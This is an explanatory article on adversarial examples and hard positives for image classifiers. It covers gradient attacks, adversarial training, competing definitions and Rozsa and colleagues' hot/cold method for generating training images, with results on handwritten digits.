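# Hard positives and adversarial examples: why robust image classifiers still fail on natural-looking inputs

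## Classifiers, adversarial examples and robust training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Research on the robustness of classifiers has concentrated on attacks that add noise to a photograph, too faint for people to see, to make the classifier switch from the right class to a wrong one. Researchers have found ways to train classifiers that resist this noise much of the time, but these classifiers often fail on photographs with no added noise.

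Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One was a large network with a design called ConvNeXt-L, which they trained to resist noise. It labels 78.1% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list an accuracy of 60.1% for a noise-resistant ConvNeXt-L from the same project when attack software can shift every colour value in the picture by up to 4 steps out of 255. On ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 real photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, the noise-resistant network scores only 17.7% without any added noise. The same design after ordinary training scores 27.1% on ObjectNet,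 down from 84.3% on ImageNet, so robust training does not explain most of the drop, but it did not prevent the drop either, and the robust version scored lower.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet, as a list x of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The classifier is a function f, with adjustable parameters θ (about 198 million in ConvNeXt-L), that turns x into one score per class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

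Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the classifier's answer is when the correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

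We can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives a slope for each colour value in the image, which shows whether increasing that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Ordinary training doesn't need these slopes, but they are useful to an attacker.

Each possible image is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class. A decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where two classes tie for the top score, and a misclassified photograph is a point on the wrong side of a boundary. Training constrains the boundaries only through labelled images, so a boundary can run almost anywhere in parts of the space far from those images.

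### Adversarial examples within a norm bound

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose, usually by an amount people cannot see, so that a classifier gets it wrong. To make "an amount people cannot see" exact, researchers put a limit on the size of the change. In the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use, a changed picture x′ is a successful attack on a picture x of class y when two conditions hold:

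the top-scoring class of f(x′) is not y, and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which reduces a list of pixel changes to one number, and ε (epsilon) is the norm bound, the largest value that number may take. The two most common norms in the literature are l2 and l-infinity. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel. For example, in a grey picture of four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, one change might add 0.1 to two pixels and subtract 0.1 from the other two, while another adds 0.2 to a single pixel. Both changes have an l2 norm of 0.2, but the l-infinity norm is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. An l-infinity bound of 0.1 therefore allows only the first.

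A value of ε means little without its norm. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the general rule that the l2 norm of a change can reach √d times its l-infinity norm, where d is the number of values in the input. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, Croce and colleagues list the usual bounds as 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. Each image has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 in every value has an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 bound. For ImageNet, the usual l-infinity bound is 4/255.

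These limits are an imperfect stand-in for human judgement of whether two images look the same. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that similar-looking images can be far apart in such a norm, even though images close together in it do look alike. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees barely changes how it looks to a person, but it changes nearly every pixel, so the distance can be large. A norm bound therefore covers only a small part of what people would accept as the same picture.

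### Finding the worst noise

The four-pixel picture also shows why faint noise works. A toy classifier labels a picture "cat" when 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ is above zero and "dog" when it is below. The picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4) scores +0.5, so it is labeled a cat. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 lowers the first and third and raises the second and fourth. The result, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), scores −0.1 and is labeled a dog. Each pixel changed by only 0.1, but every change lowered the score, by 0.6 in total. When an attacker can change 150,528 values, each change can be far smaller.

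The attacker in that example used only the sign of each slope and moved every pixel the full permitted distance. Wang and colleagues explain that under an l2 bound, the best direction instead moves each pixel in proportion to its slope, so the sensitive pixels get most of the budget. An l2 budget of 0.1 used this way lowers the toy score by only 0.32, and the image is still classified as a cat.

A real network is not a plain weighted sum, but over a short distance it behaves roughly like one. The fast gradient sign method relies on this. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture once and takes a single step:

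x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

∇ₓ L is the list of slopes of L, one per colour value. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) describes the added pattern as looking like dense random noise. As the step grows, the score of the original class falls until another class scores higher.

One long step can overshoot, since the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes before each:

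xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step length and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the bound whenever a step takes it outside. For l-infinity, the projection clips any colour value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. On CIFAR-10, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a bound of 8/255. A pixel can reach the limit in four steps, which leaves six in which the attack can still change direction.

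PGD may not find the worst noise within the bound, because the loss of a neural network rises and falls in complicated ways. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and compared the final losses. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from experiments on two datasets of small images and doesn't rule out a rare, much worse point.

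### Adversarial training and what it promises

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of labelled pictures, the program first runs PGD against the network as it stands, then updates the parameters on the attacked pictures with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) in D of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

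D is the distribution that the training pictures come from, and δ is the noise. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst noise for a given picture and network, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters for which even that noise does little harm. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any picture drawn from D would have an adversarial example within the bound.

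In practice nobody gets near zero. The usual yardstick is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. The ideal version would count a picture only if the classifier is right for every permitted change, but Croce and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Any actual attack may miss something, so the published figures are upper bounds. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% of its test pictures in 2017. Huang and colleagues report 72.0% at 8/255, under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, with 95.1% on clean pictures. Their best ImageNet figure at 4/255 is 56.4%. This is a large gain over an undefended network, whose accuracy under attack can fall to zero. It also means that more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and over four in ten of the ImageNet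 ones, still have a known failure within the bound. (A "robust classifier" is any classifier trained or certified to withstand changes within a stated bound, however well it manages.)

The adversarial training formula averages over pictures like those in the training set and takes the maximum loss over a small ball around each. A hard positive can lie outside all of these balls, in a region the formula does not cover. It may be a clear photograph of a lion, but adversarial training does not directly teach the classifier to label it "lion".

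Reznik and colleagues tested how closely boundaries outside the balls match human ones. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers put in different classes, such as "lion" and "container ship". They then asked ten people to choose between the two classes for each picture. A person's choice matched the majority of the other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers matched people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target them. Their average had to be 50%, because when two classifiers disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the viewer. But a classifier with human-like boundaries would have done better than the rest, and none did. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people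 agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Transfer, distribution shift and spurious features

An attacker often cannot see inside the target network and so cannot compute its gradients. The attacker can instead use a different model to make the adversarial input, because an input that fools one model frequently fools another, even one with a different number of layers or different training data. These transferred attacks are weaker than direct attacks against adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate under direct attack and 64% accurate under transferred attacks.

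Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as new camera angles, new places or a change in the weather. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial noise, often brought little or no robustness to shifts in real photographs.

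A spurious feature correlates with a class in the training data but doesn't define it. The standard teaching example is Waterbirds, a set of composite images described in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022). In 95% of the training images, land birds appear in front of land and water birds in front of water. A classifier can therefore score well by relying on the background, but it will then misclassify a land bird in front of a lake.

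### Positives and hard examples

The word "positive" comes from tasks with a yes-or-no answer. For a given class, a positive is a true member and a negative is anything else. A photograph of an alligator is a positive for "American alligator" even if a classifier labels it as something else. Some positives are hard for classifiers to recognize. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found real photographs of a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

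The term "hard" comes from a training practice called hard-example mining. A face detector, for example, examines thousands of patches in each picture, and nearly all of them are easy negatives, such as sky or wall, from which it has nothing left to learn. Engineers therefore search for the negatives that the current model mistakes for faces and train on those. Rozsa and colleagues, who introduced hard positive generation, applied the idea to hard positives, which are true members of a class that the model rejects.

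Searching for hard positives at random is slow. Rozsa and colleagues generated a million variants of handwritten digits by randomly shifting and distorting them slightly, then ran them through three small networks. The networks misclassified only about 2.2% of the variants, so the researchers used the gradient to choose how to change the images instead.

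## How hard positives differ from adversarial examples

Rozsa and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a goldfish. They changed the picture in several ways, and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled one version "mud turtle" and another "starfish". Only the mud turtle version counted as an adversarial image, because the starfish version scored too low on their measure of similarity to the original photograph.

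A wrong answer is therefore only one of the conditions that an input may have to meet. The definitions in the literature draw on six, often without separating them:

- The classifier gives the wrong class.
- People still assign the input to the class it is scored against.
- The input is close to an original image, by some stated measure.
- The change is the smallest one that fools the classifier.
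- People do not notice the change.
- The input could occur without anybody editing or generating it.

A hard positive has to meet only the first two conditions. It may also meet the others, so a picture can be both a hard positive and an adversarial example.

### What each definition requires

The usual norm-bounded definition, which *SDM* (2026) still uses, includes any change within ε that fools the classifier, not only the smallest. It doesn't mention human viewers, and researchers who use it assume that an image of a goldfish still shows a goldfish after so little noise is added.

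Rozsa and colleagues ask for more. For a photograph x of class y, their adversarial image is

the x̃ with the smallest d(x, x̃), among those with f(x̃) ≠ y and PASS(x, x̃) ≥ τ

Here d is a measure of difference, PASS is a score for how similar two images are once a program has aligned them, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A hard positive also has to clear a PASS threshold, but it need not be the nearest such image. It is made by multiplying the change to the original image by a constant of 1 or more. For example, the goldfish image altered to be classified as a mud turtle lies just across the decision boundary, and increasing the same change slightly moves it further across. The images are aligned first to allow changes that people can see but would accept as another view of the same thing, such as a face from a slightly different angle.

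*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which the attacker's image does not have to be a modified version of a given original. Defenders submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. An attacker wins with any image that every human judge calls a bird and the classifier confidently labels a bicycle, or the reverse. The attacker may add noise, rotate a photograph, or try one photograph after another until the classifier fails. In a goldfish version of the contest, the attacker could win with a new photograph of a different goldfish if the classifier confidently mislabeled it.

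These rules are narrower than the idea of a hard positive, because they exclude low-confidence errors and any image on which a single judge disagrees. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a borderline case, a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag that a vision model tagged only as "material". Goodfellow's family could tell it was fruit, and their top guess was apple, but they were not sure. The photograph might pass a majority vote but would fail a unanimous one. The number of hard positives in a collection therefore depends partly on how much agreement its makers require.

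Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, bring the original image back. They start from a picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. A changed version x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if:

1. people most often give x′ the same label as x;
2. the classifier gives x′ some other label;
3. people's average rating of how edited x′ looks is within Δ of their average rating for the originals.

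Their own study sets Δ at 0.2. There is no limit on pixel changes, and changed images are compared with real images from the same source, so a changed ImageNet picture may be as grainy and badly lit as other ImageNet pictures.

Suppose somebody pastes the goldfish into a snowy field and a classifier confidently calls it a snowplough. The picture is a hard positive because every viewer still sees a goldfish, and it would be eligible for a goldfish version of Brown and colleagues' contest. But it fails the third condition of Fazlija and colleagues because every viewer can also tell that the picture is fake.

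In the table, "no" means that the definition does not require the condition, though an input may still meet it.

| Kind of input | Classifier wrong | Label kept | Close to an original | Smallest change | Change unnoticed | Could occur naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded adversarial example | Yes | Assumed | Yes, within ε | No | Assumed | No |
| Nearest image above a PASS threshold | Yes | Assumed | Yes, by PASS | Yes | No, but must look plausible | No |
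| Hard positive above a PASS threshold | Yes | Assumed | Yes, by PASS | No | No, but must look plausible | No |
| Hard positive in general | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Unrestricted example, contest rules | Yes, confidently | Yes, all judges agree | No | No | No | No |
| Unrestricted example, three-part definition | Yes | Yes, by most common label | Needs an original, but no pixel limit | No | Yes | No |
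| Natural adversarial example | Yes | Yes | No | No | Nothing to notice | Yes |
| True class changes, answer does not | Yes, for the new class | No, it must change | Yes, within ε | No | No | No |

### Visible edits and second objects

Fazlija and colleagues present their definition as a formal version of what two earlier contests already meant. But one of these, by Brown and colleagues, requires neither an original image nor an edit that escapes notice. In the other, which Chen, Mao and colleagues describe in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), the attacker makes "large and visible modifications". This is closer to Fazlija and colleagues' definition than it sounds, because they have in mind a viewer who sees only the changed picture. Such a viewer would find nothing odd about a green wall that was white in the original, even though the change is obvious when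 the two pictures are side by side.

Chen and colleagues' competition gave zero to any picture whose meaning had changed and deducted marks from pictures that only looked worse. The winning team responded with norm-bounded noise, using for each picture the smallest of seven l-infinity budgets, from 4 to 64 out of 255, that fooled a set of stand-in models. So even with no limit on pixel changes, a score that rewards resemblance to the original can lead attackers to keep those changes small.

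*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that whether an edit has to go unnoticed depends on who will see or hear it. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the audience wants the stream to work and will tolerate a cropped picture. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement may need it to sound innocent to people in the room. The third condition of Fazlija and colleagues fits the advertisement but not the boxing match. It also doesn't fit when we only want to know whether a classifier can recognize a goldfish, because nobody is trying to hide anything.

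Their requirement of a single correct label is more widely useful. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) let the subject's pose and background vary freely as long as people still recognize it as the main content. They also add a less prominent object to the background to absorb some of the attack's changes. In one setting, this object belongs to the class the attacker wants the classifier to output. For the goldfish, that could mean a teapot on a shelf behind the bowl and a classifier that outputs "teapot". The classifier has missed the main subject but correctly labeled another object in the picture, so the picture is a doubtful hard positive. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded such cases from their collection of real photographs by having graduate students memorize the classes and reject any picture that showed more than one.

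### Why natural errors are not just noise attacks of size zero

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, arrange the categories as nested sets. They write O(x) for the label that a perfect human judge would give, and define:

natural: x is a natural image and f(x) ≠ O(x)

constrained: x + δ, where x is a natural image, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ)

unconstrained: x is any allowable image and f(x) ≠ O(x)

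Every natural adversarial example is then also a constrained one, and every constrained example is also an unconstrained one. The first inclusion holds only because the perturbation δ may be zero. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that under its definition, too, a perturbation of zero is adversarial if the classifier is already wrong about x.

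A defence against small noise may not cover natural errors, because a noise attack explores only the balls around the photographs it starts from, while the constrained set includes a ball around every natural image that could exist. Suppose there are two photographs of the same goldfish, one in a bowl and one in a plastic bag, and the classifier labels the second "jellyfish". The second photograph is in the constrained set, as a zero-noise version of itself. But an attacker who starts from the first and may shift each colour value by 4/255 cannot reach it, because changes that small cannot turn a bowl into a bag.

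The inclusion breaks under a slightly different definition. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, call an image x a perturbation-based adversarial example only if some image x′ in the test set lies within ε of it and

f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)

where o is again the human label. The starting image now has to be one that the classifier gets right. The bag photograph no longer qualifies unless a correctly labelled test photograph happens to be almost identical to it. It still belongs to their unrestricted set, which contains every image on which the classifier and the human label disagree.

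In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained networks to recognize attributes such as age and gender in photographs of faces. For nearly 73% of the training images that the networks still got wrong, a change too small to see corrected the answer. Many natural errors therefore lie very close to the correct side of a decision boundary. This seems to blur the difference between hard positives and adversarial examples, but each corrected image is a photograph with computed noise added, so no test set would contain it as an original input.

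### When the true class changes and the answer does not

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the result an invariance adversarial example. It starts from an input x that the classifier gets right, and the changed version x* has to satisfy:

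f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

People must also be able to assign x* a definite class, so a smudge does not count. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant model still classifies it as a 3. The goldfish equivalent would be a classifier that still outputs "goldfish" after somebody paints a strawberry over the fish.

That picture no longer shows a goldfish, so for the class "goldfish" it is a negative that the classifier wrongly accepts, not a hard positive. It could serve as a hard positive for "strawberry", but only after people had looked at it and relabelled it. A testing program that carried over the old label would mark the classifier's answer as correct. The bound ε keeps the category from becoming trivial. Without it, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, any ordinary strawberry photograph that the classifier mistakes for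 a goldfish would count.

Much of the confusion comes from formulas that agree in the standard case and part ways elsewhere. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still lists them side by side. With c for the true class, a changed input x′ is adversarial under "prediction change" if f(x′) ≠ f(x), under "error region" if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), and under "corrupted instance" if f(x′) ≠ c(x). They coincide when the classifier was right about x and the change leaves the true class alone. Applied to the goldfish pictures, they give different verdicts:

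| Picture and answer | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish with faint noise, "mud turtle" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unedited goldfish in a bag, "jellyfish" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goldfish painted over as a strawberry, "goldfish" | No | Yes | No |
| Goldfish painted over as a strawberry, "strawberry" | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, the classifier is right, but two of the three formulas still count this as a successful attack. Only the error-region formula always matches real mistakes. A hard positive for "goldfish" is an error-region example for which c(x′) is still "goldfish".

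A better similarity threshold cannot replace that condition. If some picture of a goldfish lies further from the original than the painted strawberry does, any threshold tight enough to exclude the strawberry also excludes that goldfish. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since anyone who had such a measure could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Their proof covers every measure of similarity, including PASS. If people still see a goldfish in the starfish version of the goldfish, the threshold has excluded a hard positive.

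### Names with several meanings

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", says it has no agreed definition. He prefers to define it by intent, as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The apple in the mesh bag counts because Goodfellow looked for a setting that would make the model misclassify it. An input that fails to cause a mistake also counts, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

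The meaning of "natural adversarial example" is even less settled. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for an unmodified photograph. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues had earlier reserved it for misclassified pictures that an imperceptible change corrects. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, apply it to photographs in which an image generator has changed the background, the weather or the surface of the object. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) attributes a similar usage to work that renamed unrestricted adversarial examples. Song, Go and Jung's usage would therefore include a picture of a goldfish bowl that a generator has filled with fog, while Hendrycks and colleagues' would exclude it. Readers need to know which kind of picture was tested before comparing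 success rates reported for "natural adversarial examples".

"Hard positive" also has other uses. In metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, it means the image that the network places farthest from a given image of the same class, as in *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (2019). A goldfish seen from below could be the hard positive for one seen from above even if a classifier labels both correctly. *A-Fast-RCNN* (Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2017) uses the term for training an object detector. A second network blanks out or rotates parts of the detector's internal representation of an object, which makes the object harder to recognize without changing its label. These changes don't alter the pixels, so there is no altered picture for a person to check.

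## Generating hard positives from a classifier's gradients

By 2016, researchers were already training classifiers on adversarial images, but they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier fail. The fast gradient sign method gives only one direction of change for each image. Rozsa and colleagues wanted more variety and argued that the smallest change was not the most useful one to learn from. Their method finds many directions in which to change a training image, follows each one until the classifier fails, and then goes a little further. They used the PASS score to judge whether the result could still be taken for a view of the original.

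### How PASS compares two pictures

PASS compares a changed picture x̃ with its original x in two stages, and the first one lines them up. A program looks for a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H that moves the pixels of one image as if somebody had photographed a flat print from another angle. This covers shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of size. If ψ is the changed picture after realignment, the program picks the H that minimizes

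‖ x̄/‖x̄‖ − ψ̄/‖ψ̄‖ ‖

The bar over x and ψ means the program has subtracted each picture's average brightness. Dividing by the length then removes differences in overall contrast. For unit vectors u and v, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so minimizing the distance between the two pictures also maximizes their correlation.

The second stage measures structural similarity, an index that engineers first developed for judging image compression. Around each pixel, the program compares a patch a of the original with the matching patch b of the aligned picture. Each patch is 11 pixels wide, and the pixels near its centre count most. With μ for a patch's mean brightness, σ for its standard deviation and σ_ab for the covariance of the two patches, the comparison has three parts:

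luminance = (2μ_a μ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ_a σ_b + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)

structure = (σ_ab + C₃) / (σ_a σ_b + C₃)

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. PASS is the product of the three parts, averaged over all pixels. Two identical pictures score 1.

Noise on a plain background lowers this score sharply. If patch a is completely flat, σ_a is zero and the contrast part becomes C₂/(σ_b² + C₂), which falls quickly as noise roughens patch b. The same noise on a detailed texture lowers the score much less. PASS can therefore rank two pictures in the opposite order from the l-infinity norm. Rozsa and colleagues give an example using the goldfish photograph and ResNet-152, a deeper ImageNet network. The fast gradient sign version changes no colour value by more than 4 out of 255 and has a PASS of 0.917. A version made with their own method changes some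 values by as much as 14 and has a PASS of 0.992. Only the first version falls within the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255.

We don't know whether people's judgements would match the PASS scores here. Rozsa and colleagues chose structural similarity because of earlier research on human vision, but they report no experiment in which viewers rated their pictures. PASS also doesn't measure some obvious changes. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) explain in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* that the program converts both pictures to greyscale first, so a goldfish recoloured green at the same grey level would still score 1. The alignment stage has little to correct in these experiments, since the method adds a pattern to a picture and never shifts or rotates it.

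There is no standard threshold either. Rozsa and colleagues expect a suitable value to vary with the dataset and the network. They rejected a version of the goldfish that scored 0.663 and accepted one that scored 0.975.

### A direction for each wrong class

Their first change to the fast gradient sign method was to drop the sign. The fast gradient value method moves the picture along the raw gradient,

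η = ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)

so that pixels with steep slopes change most, as in the best attack under an l2 bound. On a handwritten 9 that both methods turned into a 4, the sign version spread noise over almost the whole picture and scored a PASS of 0.727. The raw gradient concentrated on fewer pixels and scored 0.979, although its largest single change was bigger (22 against 13).

There is still only one such direction for each picture. To see what it does to the classes, we can write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the class scores z, as Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) do in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*:

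L = −z_y + log( Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) )

The slope of this loss with respect to a wrong class's score is pᵢ, the probability the classifier gives that class. For the correct class, the slope is p_y − 1, which is negative. Moving along the gradient therefore lowers the correct class's score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable wrong class rises the most.

The hot/cold method lets the attacker choose the competitor. Rozsa and colleagues call the chosen class "hot" and the current class "cold". They work with h(x), the list of class scores just before the softmax function, and build a list ω of the same length:

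- ω_j = |h_j(x)| if j is the hot class
- ω_j = −h_j(x) if j is the cold class
- ω_j = 0 for every other class

The absolute value is there because an unlikely class may have a negative score, and the method still has to push it up. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer, then carries ω down to the pixels. The result is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores:

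η = Σ_j ω_j ∇ₓ h_j(x)

Here is how the two methods treat a goldfish picture in a classifier with only three classes. The scores are invented.

| | Goldfish | Mud turtle | Starfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Push from the loss gradient | −0.054 | +0.047 | +0.006 |
| Hot/cold push, mud turtle hot | −6 | +3 | 0 |
| Hot/cold push, starfish hot | −6 | 0 | +1 |

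Only the relative sizes of the values in a row matter, because the next step of the method decides how far to move in that direction. A classifier with ten classes gives nine hot/cold directions for each picture, and one with 1,000 classes gives 999.

### Finding the boundary and going past it

The program adds a multiple of η to the picture and increases that multiple in growing steps until the classifier's answer changes. It then runs a binary search between the last two multiples to find the smallest one that causes the mistake. Every picture it produces has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255.

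To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each score in the invented example depends on a separate set of pixels, so that adding t times the pattern moves each score by t times its push. With the mud turtle hot, the goldfish score is 6 − 6t and the mud turtle score is 3 + 3t. A search that tries t = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 finds the first mistake at 0.7, where the mud turtle score is 5.1 and the goldfish score is 1.8. The program then repeatedly halves the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 to close in on t = 1/3, where both scores are 4.

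The picture with this nearly minimal change is the adversarial image. To make hard positives, Rozsa and colleagues multiplied the change by 1.05 or 1.10. In the example, 1.05 gives t = 0.35 and mud turtle leads 4.05 to 3.90, while with 1.10 it leads 4.10 to 3.80. The extra scaling moves the picture far enough that training on it should push the boundary outwards, without adding much to the visible change.

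When the starfish is the hot class, the goldfish score falls to 3 at t = 0.5, level with the mud turtle, while the starfish has reached only 1.5. The search stops there and the answer is "mud turtle", although the starfish was the target. Rozsa and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success. In their goldfish experiment with ResNet-152, using the thirteenth most similar class as the hot class led to the answer "cock" (a rooster), and so did the ordinary fast gradient sign method. Different directions produce different pixel patterns but can lead to the same mistake, so the number of directions can overstate how many different mistakes they uncover.

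### Retraining on handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Rozsa and colleagues trained three copies of LeNet, a small network, from different random starting points. They used each network to generate altered images, then fine-tuned it three times with these images, in a different random order each time. This produced nine retrained networks for each type of altered image.

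They tested these networks on the ordinary test digits and on 70,000 altered digits held out of training. There were 5,000 altered digits of each of 14 types: fast gradient sign, fast gradient value, hot/cold targeting each of the nine wrong classes, closest-class hot/cold scaled by 1.05 and by 1.10, and a version of hot/cold that used only the signs of the gradients.

| Pictures used in retraining | Error on ordinary test digits | Error on held-out altered digits |
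|---|---|---|
| Hot/cold, nine targets, scaled by 1.05 | 0.673% ± 0.035 | 14.85% |
| Hot/cold, nine targets | 0.683% ± 0.057 | 21.10% |
| A million random variants | 0.697% ± 0.021 | 48.35% |
| Fast gradient value | 0.697% ± 0.031 | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold, five targets | 0.723% ± 0.047 | 21.52% |
| Hot/cold, five targets, signs only | 0.733% ± 0.032 | 29.29% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.790% ± 0.122 | 31.06% |
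| None (original networks) | 0.937% ± 0.110 | 64.21% |

On ordinary digits, the best retrained networks made about 67 mistakes in 10,000, against 94 for the original networks. This gain is hard to attribute to hard positives in particular. The original networks trained for 10,000 iterations and the retrained ones for 20,000 more, and Rozsa and colleagues report no network that spent the extra iterations on ordinary digits alone. The closest thing to a control is the networks trained for 30,000 iterations on random variants, a million shifted and distorted digits. These were mostly easy, and the original networks misclassified only about 2.2% of them. The networks trained on them did almost as well on ordinary digits as the best hot/cold networks, and Rozsa and colleagues say the difference is not statistically significant.

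On the altered digits, however, training with random variants left the error at 48.35%, while training with far fewer hot/cold pictures, about 340,000, reduced it to 21.10% without scaling and 14.85% with scaling. Longer training cannot easily explain a gap that large.

The sets also differ in size, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from diversity. The fast gradient value set had only 37,663 pictures, about a ninth as many as the full hot/cold set. Going from five hot/cold targets to nine lowered the error on altered digits by less than half a point.

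The benefit of scaling also needs some caution. It lowered the error on altered digits by 6.25 points, or about 4,400 of the 70,000 test pictures. But 10,000 of those were themselves scaled versions, a kind found only in the scaled training set. The whole improvement could have come from them, and Rozsa and colleagues don't report the errors by type, which would show whether it did. On ordinary digits, scaling prevented one mistake in 10,000 pictures.

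They also sorted the generated pictures by PASS score and trained networks on one range at a time. Networks trained on the pictures most similar to their originals did worst, with higher error on ordinary digits and much higher error on altered digits. Networks trained on the least similar pictures also did worse than those trained on the middle ranges. Networks trained only on pictures with scores from 0.8 to 0.9 did well on altered digits from every range. This is the paper's best evidence for its central idea, that a useful training picture is changed somewhat more than the minimum needed to cause a misclassification.

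### How far is too far?

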